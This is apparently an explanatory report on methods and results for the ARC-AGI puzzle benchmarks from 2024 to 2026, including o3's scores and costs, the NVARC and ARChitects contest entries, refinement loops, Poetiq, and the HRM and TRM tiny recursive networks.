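The two approaches also combine easily. The system can run a program on the demonstrations and discard it if it fails. It cannot check a predicted grid this way, but it always has one to submit. The combined system therefore writes thousands of programs, uses those that reproduce the demonstrations, and submits the predicted grid when none does. About 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations still gave a wrong test answer.

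At full size, induction with 20,000 programs per task solved 38% of the public evaluation tasks, transduction with test-time training solved 43%, and the combination solved 56.75%. The two methods therefore had up to 24 points in common, well over half of what induction solved. In one of the smaller experiments, they scored 11% and 13.5% separately and 19.5% combined, so they shared at most five points. The overlap seems to have grown as both methods improved, as one would expect if any strong method can solve the easier tasks. Even so, adding induction to transduction raised the full-size score by nearly 14 points.

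The paper won the contest's top paper award, but the full system was too slow for Kaggle. A reduced version, with fewer than 400 programs per task and no test-time training, scored 36.5% on the public evaluation set and 19% on the private one. Induction alone scored 14% on the public set and 4% on the private one. A joint entry with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested outside the contest, scored 62.8% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private set.

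Li and colleagues considered whether training on 400,000 synthetic puzzles was cheating on a test meant to reward learning from few examples. They argued that their real training data was the 160 seeds, and that computation produced the rest. In their paper, Franzen and colleagues left out the synthetic collection because some of its puzzles might closely resemble the evaluation tasks. The same concern applies to any system that trains on the test format, including commercial ones.

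### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

In 2024, ARC Prize opened a second leaderboard for systems that rely on commercial models. The first leader was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His system had GPT-4o write about 2,000 Python programs for each task, ran them on the demonstrations, had the model repair promising ones, and submitted the best.

Greenblatt reported that the system scored 50% on public tasks. ARC Prize reran it and reported in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that it scored 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private one, so it did no worse on hidden tasks than on public ones. Scoring may explain part of the drop from 50%, since Greenblatt's chart of accuracy counted three guesses per grid and ARC Prize allows two.

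The same table shows large drops for other systems. Wind's program, rerun for comparison, fell from 39% on the public set to 17% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o without Greenblatt's search fell from 9% to 5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 21% to 14%. The public tasks were easier, and language models may have been trained on solutions posted to GitHub. Checking programs against the demonstrations may reduce some of the effect of memorization, because a partly memorized answer rarely turns into code that runs correctly. With 100 semi-private tasks, though, the standard error at a score of 43% is about five points, so a modest real drop could have gone undetected.

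Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compares this with brute-force search, where accuracy improves in the same way, and estimates that beating the benchmark with this method would take over 100 million programs per task. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings. If "beating" means scoring 85%, the estimate implies a gain of a little under three percentage points per doubling.

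Better guidance turned out to be more efficient than generating more programs. Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs, kept the ones that came closest to the demonstrations, and asked for improved versions over several rounds. This refinement loop, which used the demonstrations as feedback, needed at most 500 programs per task and scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The ARChitects scored almost the same, 53.5%, but on a different hidden set and with far less computing. ARC Prize put the computing allowance on the second leaderboard, where Berman competed, at about 1,000 times Kaggle's.

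### o3's two scores

OpenAI trains its "o-series" models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The first of them, o1-preview, came out in September 2024 and scored 18% on the semi-private set, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet although it took more than ten times as long. OpenAI presented its successor, o3, on 20 December. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results at two levels of computing power:

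| | Samples per task | Tokens per semi-private task | Semi-private score | Public evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% | 91.5% |

Each sample, or complete attempt at a task, averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs. At three-quarters of a word per token, the high-compute run produced about 43 million words per puzzle. That run passed the 85% mark but could not win the grand prize, which required an open entry within Kaggle's limits.

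OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. ARC Prize publishes those tasks for training, and the ARChitects trained their model on imitations of all 400. Anyone can retrain the ARChitects' model without the ARC data to measure how much that data helped. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 that had not been trained on the tasks, so it could not tell how much of o3's score came from that training.

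### A cost that moved by a factor of ten

In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that o3's low-compute run on the 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 a task. Willison (2024) highlighted the total in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. OpenAI withheld the cost of the high-compute run, but ARC Prize reported that it used 172 times as much computing power, which would put the cost at about $2,900 a task.

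OpenAI was not selling this version of o3, so all these figures rested on an assumed price per token. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the much higher price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. The estimate for the high-compute run rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task, as Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro. The token counts never changed, so it is easy to work out what each price implies for a semi-private task:

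| Price in use | Per million tokens | Low compute, per task | High compute, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 (o3-pro) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Dividing ARC Prize's published costs by its token counts gives the December 2024 and March 2025 prices per token. Whether the low-compute result fits under the $10,000 cap also depends on the price. At $600 per million tokens, the semi-private run alone would have cost about $20,000. The high-compute run exceeds the cap at all three prices.

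ARC Prize's page now lists the low-compute run at $26 per semi-private task and $167 per public task, although the public tasks used fewer tokens each. The semi-private figure uses the o3-pro price, but the public figure still uses the o1-pro price and would be about $22 at the o3-pro price. ARC Prize estimated in the same post that a person would solve these tasks for about $5 each.

### The o3 that people could buy

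OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it at once. The released model scored 41% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 1.9% and 2.9% at those settings, or two to four tasks out of 120.

At the high setting, o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) warns against using that figure. The fastest answers were the most accurate, and the tasks with no answer tended to be ones that the lower settings also failed. Counting every missing answer as wrong gives about 30%, which would be just as misleading because it is too low.

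OpenAI confirmed that the model on sale was different from the December version, which is now called o3-preview and never reached customers. The released model used less computing power, had been adapted for chat and other products, and had not been trained directly on ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some from the web. Because several things changed at once, the drop from 75.7% to 53% doesn't show how much the ARC training had contributed. At its medium setting, the released model scored about the same as the ARChitects' entry from five months earlier.

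### New ability or expensive search

Chollet, writing for ARC Prize, called o3's result a genuine breakthrough, mainly because four years of ever larger models had raised OpenAI's score only from 0% to 5%. He argued that greater size alone could not explain a jump to 75.7%. In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small procedures and retrieves one that fits the prompt, so it fails when a puzzle needs a procedure it has never seen. OpenAI had not described how o3 worked, but Chollet speculated that it could build new procedures by trying many chains of reasoning and keeping the promising ones.

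On this account, o3 is a form of program search, with the programs written in English. The disagreement is about how much of the score came from good guidance and how much from the number of attempts. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that when the cost estimate rose, AI researcher Toby Ord emphasized the number of attempts, pointing out that o3 had needed 1,024 at each task for its best score. Three months before o3, ARC Prize had similarly written that a system needing 100 guesses might only appear intelligent.

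Going from 6 samples to 1,024 raised o3's score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 for each doubling. This suggests that the number of samples doesn't explain most of its score. It earned most of its points with six samples, whereas Greenblatt needed 2,048 programs from GPT-4o to reach 43%. However, each of o3's samples was very long, and six could contain a lot of search if the model was trying and rejecting ideas within its chain of reasoning. Greenblatt and Berman had also shown that plenty of computing power and a way to check programs could raise an older model's score, from 5% to 43% in Greenblatt's case and from 14% to 54% in Berman's. Chollet is probably right that extra computing power could not have brought GPT-4 to o3's level on any realistic budget, but the older models could do better than their unaided scores suggest.

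The weakness in ARC-AGI-1 that the organisers had found by counting the tasks solved by at least one 2020 entry was also growing. ARC Prize reported in the same post that a large ensemble of Kaggle entries that used little compute could score 81% on the private set, higher than the score of o3's low-compute run on the semi-private set.

ARC-AGI-2 was the better test. Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on its puzzles even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored under 3%. This result is compatible with a real but shallow new ability, enough to combine a few familiar steps but not to handle the interacting rules of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet did not regard o3 as artificial general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even the high-compute run missed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1.

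The objection about expense weakened within a year. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 per task, which *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) compares with about $200 for o3-preview. At the o3-pro price that ARC Prize adopted a month later, Gemini 3 Pro was still about 50 times cheaper, rather than 400 times. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had all reached 98.5%, according to AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compares models and their prices. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $3.75 per million output tokens, less than a twentieth of the price ARC Prize now uses for o3-preview.

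A score near o3's did not require tens of millions of tokens per puzzle. The later scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from practice on similar puzzles. The top eight models on AnotherWrapper's list all score between 97.5% and 98.5%, a spread of one task out of 100, so ARC-AGI-1 can no longer rank them.

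## The 2025 contest: 24% for 20 cents against 54% for 31 dollars

The 2025 Kaggle contest, which ran from 26 March to 3 November, replaced the outdated first benchmark with ARC-AGI-2. It drew 1,455 teams, about as many as the year before, and 15,154 entries. The best entry solved 24% of the private tasks, far short of the 85% needed for the $700,000 grand prize, at an estimated cost of 20 cents a task. Commercial systems scored higher that autumn but cost far more. By December, software that the startup Poetiq had built around a Google model had solved 54% of the semi-private tasks for about $31 each.

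The three leading entries all used test-time training, the method behind the best scores of 2024. NVARC won with 24.03%. The ARChitects, the 2024 winners, came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%.

### NVARC: 103,000 puzzles and a small model

NVARC consists of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, two members of a group of Kaggle specialists at Nvidia. The contest's limits worked out to twelve minutes on one chip per task, which, according to Nvidia, was too little for a language model to reason at length about every puzzle. The pair therefore did the heavy reasoning before submission, when no limit applied, by having large models invent training puzzles. They then trained a small model on those puzzles and entered it in the contest.

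Open-weight language models broke puzzle ideas down into simpler concepts, then wrote new puzzles along with the code to generate their grids. Sorokin and Puget (2025), in *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*, released 103,000 of these puzzles and 3.2 million rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered versions. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, reran the system a year later and put the full training set at 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 31 versions of each. About 90% of the set was synthetic.

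RE-ARC, the collection the ARChitects trained on in 2024, provides new examples of 400 known rules. A language model that invents puzzles also adds new rules, but with weaker quality control. If a puzzle's code runs without errors, each output follows from its input, but a person or a model might still be unable to infer the rule from the demonstrations, and two puzzles that look different might share one rule. Nguyen and Trinh found no check for either problem in NVARC's description of its method.

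The model was a version of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had four billion weights, half as many as the ARChitects' 2024 model. Sorokin and Puget cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens: the ten colours, a line break, and a few markers for the start and end of a grid or task.

For each new task, the software adds an adapter, a set of small extra matrices, and trains only those matrices, which saves memory and time because the model's original weights stay fixed. A weight matrix with 2,560 rows and columns holds about 6.6 million numbers, while an adapter of the size NVARC used (rank 256) modifies it with 1.3 million. The software trains the adapter on 128 versions of the demonstrations, made by combining the eight orientations of a grid with 16 recolourings. Training takes three to fifteen minutes on one of the contest's chips.

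The software then shows the model each test input in 16 versions and runs the ARChitects' depth-first search on each, keeping every grid whose probability stays above 20%. To choose among these candidates, it counts how many times the search found each one and subtracts a penalty. The penalty is the average negative logarithm of the candidate's probability in eight further versions, so it grows as the probability falls. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, which is how the ARChitects picked answers in 2024.

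Suppose the search finds candidate A ten times and candidate B four times. If A's penalty is 2 and B's is 0.1, A scores 8 and B scores 3.9. The search count usually decides the ranking, but if A looked so implausible in the other versions that its penalty rose to 12, its score would drop to −2 and B would rank higher. The two highest-scoring candidates become the two attempts.

### Where NVARC's lead came from

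The best evidence for the value of the synthetic puzzles is a comparison with the ARChitects, who spent the first half of the contest improving their 2024 system. That system had the same basic design as NVARC's but used a model twice as large, and its training data already included a big synthetic collection called ARC-Heavy. On 11 August it scored 16.94% on the live leaderboard, which used the semi-private tasks. NVARC reached 27.64% there, a lead of about 13 tasks.

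NVARC also included a tiny recursive model, a separate network with only a few million weights, but it probably added little. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's released language model without it and scored between 28.47% and 29.86% in four runs. The released model is later than the contest version, but these runs show that the design could reach such scores with the language model alone. NVARC's own puzzles are therefore the most likely main cause of its lead, although Qwen3 may also have been a better starting point than the model the ARChitects used.

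Nguyen and Trinh also tested the released model with and without test-time training. Test-time training raised its score from 2 to 6 out of 30 on unseen synthetic puzzles, and from 2 to 3 out of 18 on test grids from the public evaluation set. These samples are too small to measure the gain. In the ARChitects' 2024 experiments on ARC-AGI-1, test-time training added about 27 points.

Other teams found that synthetic puzzles do not always help. The ARChitects trained a language model to write programs that draw screens like those of old video games, which they hoped to turn into puzzles. They judged only one in 50 to 100 of the results to be new and interesting enough. A hand-picked set of 150 puzzles improved their scores too little to justify continuing.

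Nguyen and Trinh put more effort into checking their puzzles. They wrote a generator for 12,000 rules, tested that each rule behaved differently from all the others, and rejected any puzzle that one of 12 simple shortcuts could solve. None of the models they trained on the resulting 95,993 puzzles beat the models trained without them. But extra training on real, public ARC tasks raised NVARC's average semi-private score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better scheduling of the work across the four chips brought it to 33.06%.

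Their puzzles were tidier than ARC's but unlike them. The output had the same shape as the input in 10% of the pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. Each puzzle also applied a single rule made of fixed stages, while ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several interacting rules. So resemblance to real tasks seems to matter more than the number of puzzles or how carefully a program has checked them. If that is right, part of NVARC's advantage came from practice material that suited this particular test.

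### The ARChitects' model fills the whole grid at once

In the summer of 2025 the ARChitects concluded that their 2024 approach could not improve much further. Checking answers from 16 angles had made up for some of the mistakes a model makes when it writes a grid cell by cell, but the system still failed on diagonal lines, puzzles that require simulating a process, and tasks where the solver must try several arrangements.

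The ARChitects' final entry used a masked-diffusion model (ARChitects, 2025). It starts from an output grid with a "mask" token, meaning unknown, in every cell and predicts all the cells together. The team trained LLaDA, an open model of this kind with eight billion weights, by hiding a random share of the cells in the output grids and having it fill them in. They also changed how the model represents position. Text models number tokens in a single line, so a cell and the one directly below it may be 30 places apart. The new encoding records each cell's position in two dimensions, including along diagonals.

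Diffusion models usually improve an answer by re-masking some cells and predicting them again. The ARChitects found a better method five days before the contest closed. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the team added the list for "mask" to the list for the model's current guess in every cell. In training, a mask had always marked a cell that needed filling in, so the model tried to improve every cell while still having its current guess available. The team fed the result back in and repeated the step, which gave better and better grids.

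The software ran this loop for 102 steps, in two rounds of 51 that each started from scratch, and rotated or recoloured the puzzle at every step. On hard puzzles the model often alternated between two or more answers. The software counted how often each complete grid appeared and submitted the two most frequent.

The method requires the size of the output grid in advance, so the team trained a second model to predict it. On the public evaluation tasks, the main model solved about 30.5% when given the correct size, and the second model predicted the size correctly about 85% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an expected score of 26%, but the best submission scored 21.67% on the live leaderboard. The team suspected that they had tuned their choices too closely to the public evaluation tasks, although they had kept those tasks out of the training data for this measurement.

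The model was never trained on its own unfinished guesses, because the team discovered the loop too late to retrain it. They expected that training with the loop and merging the two models into one would raise the score further. Even without these changes, the diffusion model beat their older system by nearly five points on the live leaderboard.

### Live scores and final scores

MindsAI, which had kept its 2024 code secret, published its code this time and received $5,000 for third place. Its entry combined test-time training, pooling of answers from many altered copies of each puzzle, and tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the software splits text into tokens so that the model does not depend on one way of splitting it.

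All the leading teams whose live scores are known did worse on the private tasks:

| Team | Live leaderboard (semi-private) | Final (private) | Difference in tasks, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | 4.3 |
| The ARChitects | 21.67% | 16.53% | 6.2 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | 3.3 |
| Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | 6.5 |

Part of this is luck in choosing the best submission. Nguyen and Trinh measured a standard deviation of 1.94 points across repeated runs of identical NVARC setups, though their four runs of the original model varied by only 0.66. The best of ten runs is typically about one and a half standard deviations above the average, so a team that submitted one program ten times and quoted its best live score would report a score one to three points above its average.

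The private tasks may also be harder for these programs. ARC Prize balanced the sets by how well people did on them, but tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a language model. The four drops are weak evidence for this. Similar systems tend to fail on the same puzzles, so the drops are closer to one observation than to four. NVARC's drop of 3.6 points is also smaller than the standard error of the difference between two samples of 120 tasks, which is between five and six points at this score level.

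The gap has caused some confusion over the winning score. One version of Nvidia's announcement gives the public leaderboard score as 24.03%, and another gives it as 27.64%. The private score decided the prizes, but the live score is more comparable to commercial results because both come from the semi-private set.

### Refinement loops

Chollet and colleagues named the refinement loop as the main theme of 2025. In this loop, a system produces a candidate solution to one task, gets feedback on how good it is, uses that feedback to produce a better one, and repeats. Test-time training is also a refinement loop, in which the candidate is the set of adjusted weights and the feedback is the error in predicting the demonstrations. Other systems refined programs or written instructions, an approach called evolutionary program synthesis.

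Feedback on partial solutions can greatly reduce the number of attempts a system needs. Suppose a puzzle's rule has three parts and a model gets each part right one time in ten. A system that accepts only complete solutions needs about 1,000 attempts on average. One that can tell which parts are right and keep them needs about ten attempts for each part, or 30 in all. Feedback can help less on real puzzles, since a program that gets most cells right may rest on a wrong idea that no small change can fix. But the same principle explains how Berman beat Greenblatt in 2024 with far fewer programs.

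In 2025 Berman replaced the Python programs with instructions in English, as described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. The system writes up to 40 candidate instructions for a task, using as many as 36 prompts, and revises the ones that work best on the demonstrations. Some rules that would take many lines of code can be stated briefly in English, such as telling the solver to complete a damaged pattern. But English instructions are harder to check reliably, because a language model has to carry them out and may make mistakes, whereas a computer runs a Python program exactly.

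Berman's system, using xAI's Grok 4, scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a survey of evolutionary methods. The system also scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 a task. Eric Pang's system kept to Python and added a library that grows as it works, so useful code from one puzzle can help with later ones.

SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, uses the loop to improve the language model as well as the programs. The model writes and repairs many programs, then trains on the results. A program that gives the wrong output for its puzzle is still a correct solution to a different puzzle with the outputs it produced, so SOAR can relabel failed programs as correct examples and train on them too. SOAR solved 52% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks with open models and no hand-built library of operations, and it won the contest's second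 prize for papers.

The approach did not carry over easily to ARC-AGI-2. Trelis tried to extend SOAR, first spending thousands of dollars on example programs from stronger commercial models, and scored 1.67%, or two tasks out of 120 (*Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*). Barbadillo, who placed fifth, built a similar system and found that training during the search worked better than search alone for the same number of attempts (*Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, 2025). The system still solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so Barbadillo's score of 6.53% came from another method.

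A loop can only improve candidates that are already partly right, and small open models probably produced very few of those on puzzles with several interacting rules. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* describes a loop that helped modestly. A language model wrote programs using a small set of grid operations, and an evolutionary search then modified them without using the model again. Out of 60 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the original programs solved two and the evolved ones solved four more.

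### Commercial models and Poetiq

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.81 a task with no outside loop. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* describes this model and the slower Gemini 3 Deep Think as far ahead of Berman's and Pang's systems. Gemini 3 Pro scored only about two tasks higher than Berman's system. The difference in price was larger, since Berman's system had cost ten times as much per task even on the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

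Reasoning models already contain something like a refinement loop, because they check and correct their work in the long text they write before answering. The length of this text varies enormously. Chollet and colleagues found that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000. Much of the cost of the slower mode therefore goes to puzzles that the faster one can already solve.

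Poetiq's software runs Gemini 3 Pro in an external loop. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) explains that the software has the model propose a solution, collects feedback, and has the model analyse that feedback and try again. Poetiq first published scores only for public tasks, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* noted that many models do much worse on the semi-private set. ARC Prize then verified a score of 54% for the system on that set.

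The table lists these systems and the contest winner. The last column gives the cost per correct answer, which is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

| System | Score | Test set | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Semi-private | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 | $5.85 |
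| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | Semi-private | $77.16 | $171 |
| Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Semi-private | $31 | $57 |

ARC Prize (2025) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model at the time. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points and multiplied its cost by 38. With the loop, Gemini 3 Pro also beat Google's Deep Think by nine points for 40% of the price. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Gemini, at about $60 a task. Poetiq's advantage was short-lived, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% the same month, according to figures compiled by IntuitionLabs.

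Poetiq cost 155 times as much per task as NVARC ($31 against $0.20) and scored 2.25 times as high (54% against 24.03%). These ratios are rough. The scores come from different test sets, and with NVARC's live score of 27.64% the score ratio falls to 1.95. Poetiq's cost is based on a company's token prices, while NVARC's is based on an estimate of the value of Kaggle's hardware. NVARC also had no way to spend more, so the comparison doesn't show how it would have scored with a larger budget.

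Including preparation costs could change the comparison most. Lambda, which sponsored the ARChitects, gave them 16 high-end Nvidia H100 chips for the last two weeks of the contest, or 5,376 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is about $10,750, or $45 for each of the 240 hidden tasks, more than Poetiq spent per task. This estimate excludes the other machines Lambda provided, and NVARC's 20 cents excludes the cost of generating 103,000 puzzles. Training Gemini certainly cost far more, but Google spreads that expense over every use of the model, whereas NVARC's model can only solve coloured-grid puzzles.

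### Engineering, ideas and the year that followed

In December 2025 ARC Prize concluded that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85% on puzzles of this format, but that doing so cheaply still required new science and ideas. The first conclusion rested on results like Poetiq's. That small company had added 23 points to an existing model with a loop, so more of the same work might well add the remaining 31. The second conclusion reflected the contest, where the best cheap system was still 61 points short of the target. Chollet and colleagues also suspected that the commercial models had been trained on a great deal of ARC data, and could not say how much that had helped.

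Accuracy rose as ARC Prize had expected, but cost fell much faster than its verdict implied. By November 2026, Nguyen and Trinh had scored 56.67% on the semi-private set under the contest limits, using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open reasoning model. That is slightly higher than Poetiq's score, on hardware that had cost about 20 cents a task the year before. An open-source entry running offline reached 91% in the 2026 contest itself.

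Some of this was engineering. Nguyen and Trinh also worked with a smaller Qwen model, which at first scored 26.81% within the time limit. They cut off its reasoning at a fixed length, had it write a Python program after each answer to check against the demonstrations, and gave every test grid one long attempt before giving any a second. The score rose to 44.03%, about what ARC Prize had measured for the same model without a time limit. Most of the gain came from these changes to the run rather than from extra training. NVARC had moved long reasoning out of the contest run because it would not fit, but it now fitted on the same chips.

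The rest came from the open models, which had improved a great deal in a year. New ideas, more computing power and more training data may well have contributed, but contest scores cannot separate these causes. Contestants did not have to find the missing ideas themselves, because they could download a better model.

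## Tiny networks trained without pretraining

Some researchers started from random weights instead of a downloaded model, and trained networks hundreds or thousands of times smaller than NVARC's on little besides ARC puzzles. Language models get most of their ability from pretraining, a long first stage of training on general text. The small networks skip that stage, and their developers usually publish the training time and data. A rise in their scores is therefore better evidence of algorithmic progress than a rise in a commercial model's score. But each network solves only coloured-grid puzzles, and often only the ones it trained on.

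### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network with 27 million weights that scored 40.3% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. Most of the team works at Sapient Intelligence, an AI company in Singapore. The model, known as HRM, drew wide attention on social media because it seemed to beat much larger commercial models.

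HRM has two modules, each with a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates. The fast module updates its state twice, using the input grid and the slow module's state. The slow module then updates its state once, using the fast module's result. After two of these cycles, HRM converts the slow module's state into an output grid.

That grid is a draft, and HRM runs again from the states it has just reached, for up to 16 rounds. In training, the software compares the draft from each round with the correct grid and adjusts the weights. An extra output estimates whether the draft is right, so that training can move on to another puzzle early.

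The two speeds imitate the brain, where some regions change their activity more slowly than others. Wang and colleagues found that the slow module's state used about three times as many independent dimensions as the fast module's. They compared this with a ratio of about 2.25 in the mouse cortex, but conceded that the parallel is only a correlation.

Unlike a language model, which reads a puzzle's demonstrations and then its test input, HRM receives only one input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle. It has to learn each puzzle's rule during training, so its training set includes the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles, but not their test answers. The team also makes up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, much as the ARChitects did, and submits the two most common answers across them as its two attempts.

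HRM can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training, so anyone with a new puzzle has to train the network again. The often-quoted figure of 1,000 training examples excludes altered versions of the puzzles. HRM trained on 960 puzzles with up to 1,000 versions of each, or nearly a million examples in total.

### What ARC Prize found when it took HRM apart

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles in August 2025 and then removed or changed its parts one at a time. The results are in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*:

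| Change to HRM | Effect on the public evaluation score |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | About 5 points lower |
| One round in training instead of eight | About half the score |
| Training on the 400 evaluation puzzles only | 31% |
| 300 versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |
| 30 versions of each puzzle | Within 4% of the best result |

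A transformer, the standard design behind language models, came close to HRM's performance without any tuning. HRM also used more computing power, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The hierarchical design that gave the paper its title therefore contributed little.

The repeated rounds mattered far more. Going from one round to two added 13 points. The rounds seem to help mainly by improving training, since a network trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one round. Extra rounds at test time added less. Wang and colleagues had also seen little gain from extra test-time steps on ARC, although the same steps helped a great deal on Sudoku.

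ARC Prize concluded from the 31% result that most of HRM's score comes from training on the puzzles it has to solve. It guessed, without running the experiment, that training a separate network on each puzzle would give about 21%, the score of an existing method that works that way. If that is right, the conclusion is too strong. About 10 points would come from training on the other evaluation puzzles at the same time and another 10 from the public training puzzles, so roughly half of HRM's score would depend on what the network learns across many puzzles.

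HRM scored 32% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, nine points below its public score. ARC Prize called that drop "on the high side of normal variation" and pointed out that a network overfitted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less. Still, the drop undermines the most quoted comparison, in which Wang and colleagues set HRM's 40.3% against 34.5% for o3-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. Chollet and colleagues list o3-mini's score as semi-private, and HRM was slightly behind on that set.

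HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, two or three puzzles out of 120, which is too few to mean much. The runs cost $1.48 a task on ARC-AGI-1 and $1.68 on ARC-AGI-2. These costs are high for such a small network because they include all of its training, whereas the prices of commercial models and of NVARC's entry cover only the test run.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) keeps HRM's rounds but drops most of the rest, including the comparison with the brain. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of seven million weights. The network works on an answer, which is the current draft of the output grid in the network's internal format, and a hidden state, which works like scratch paper.

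1. The network starts with the input grid and fixed starting values for the answer and the hidden state.
2. It updates the hidden state six times. Each time it reads the input grid, the current answer and the current hidden state.
3. It updates the answer once, reading only the old answer and the hidden state.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, which completes one round of improvement.
5. It starts another round from the answer and hidden state it has reached, up to 16 rounds in all.

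Each round uses the two-layer network 21 times, so the computation over 16 rounds is as deep as a 672-layer network, with only two layers of weights to train. During training, the software checks the answer after every round, as in HRM.

The largest single gain came from changing how errors are traced during training. A network adjusts its weights by tracing each error back through the steps that produced it. HRM traced errors through only its last two updates, which is justified by a theorem if the hidden states have stopped changing by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that they were still changing. TRM traces errors through all seven updates of the last repetition in a round, which raised its accuracy on a set of very hard Sudokus from 56.5% to 87.4%.

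The smaller design also did better in other experiments on the same Sudokus. Doubling the number of layers lowered accuracy to 79.5%, and using two networks lowered it to 82.4%. A version that stored its draft answer in the hidden state, instead of separately, scored 71.9%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise when examples are scarce, but has no theory of why recursion helps so much.

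These findings may not all carry over to ARC. The version that did best on Sudoku has no attention, the mechanism that lets each cell in a transformer draw on any other. That version scored 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1, while a version with attention scored 44.6%.

The version of TRM with attention scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, both on public puzzles. The paper won the 2025 contest's $50,000 top paper award. Training TRM took about three days on four H100 chips, or 288 chip-hours, while the contest allowed 48 chip-hours on much weaker hardware.

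*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) describes a way to fit TRM into the contest. McGovern, of the company Trelis, first trained the model for 48 hours on 1,280 public puzzles, after which it scored 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set. During the contest run, a short second stage of 12,500 training steps adapted all the weights to the hidden puzzles. The entry scored 6.67% on the semi-private set, or eight puzzles out of 120. This was close to TRM's public score, so the small network had learned something that worked on unseen puzzles, but it was far below NVARC's 27.64% on the same leaderboard.

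Roye-Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle raised the share of puzzles TRM solved on its first guess by about 11 points. ARC Prize had found that the number of votes mattered little for HRM. These findings can both be true if a modest number of votes already gives most of the gain.

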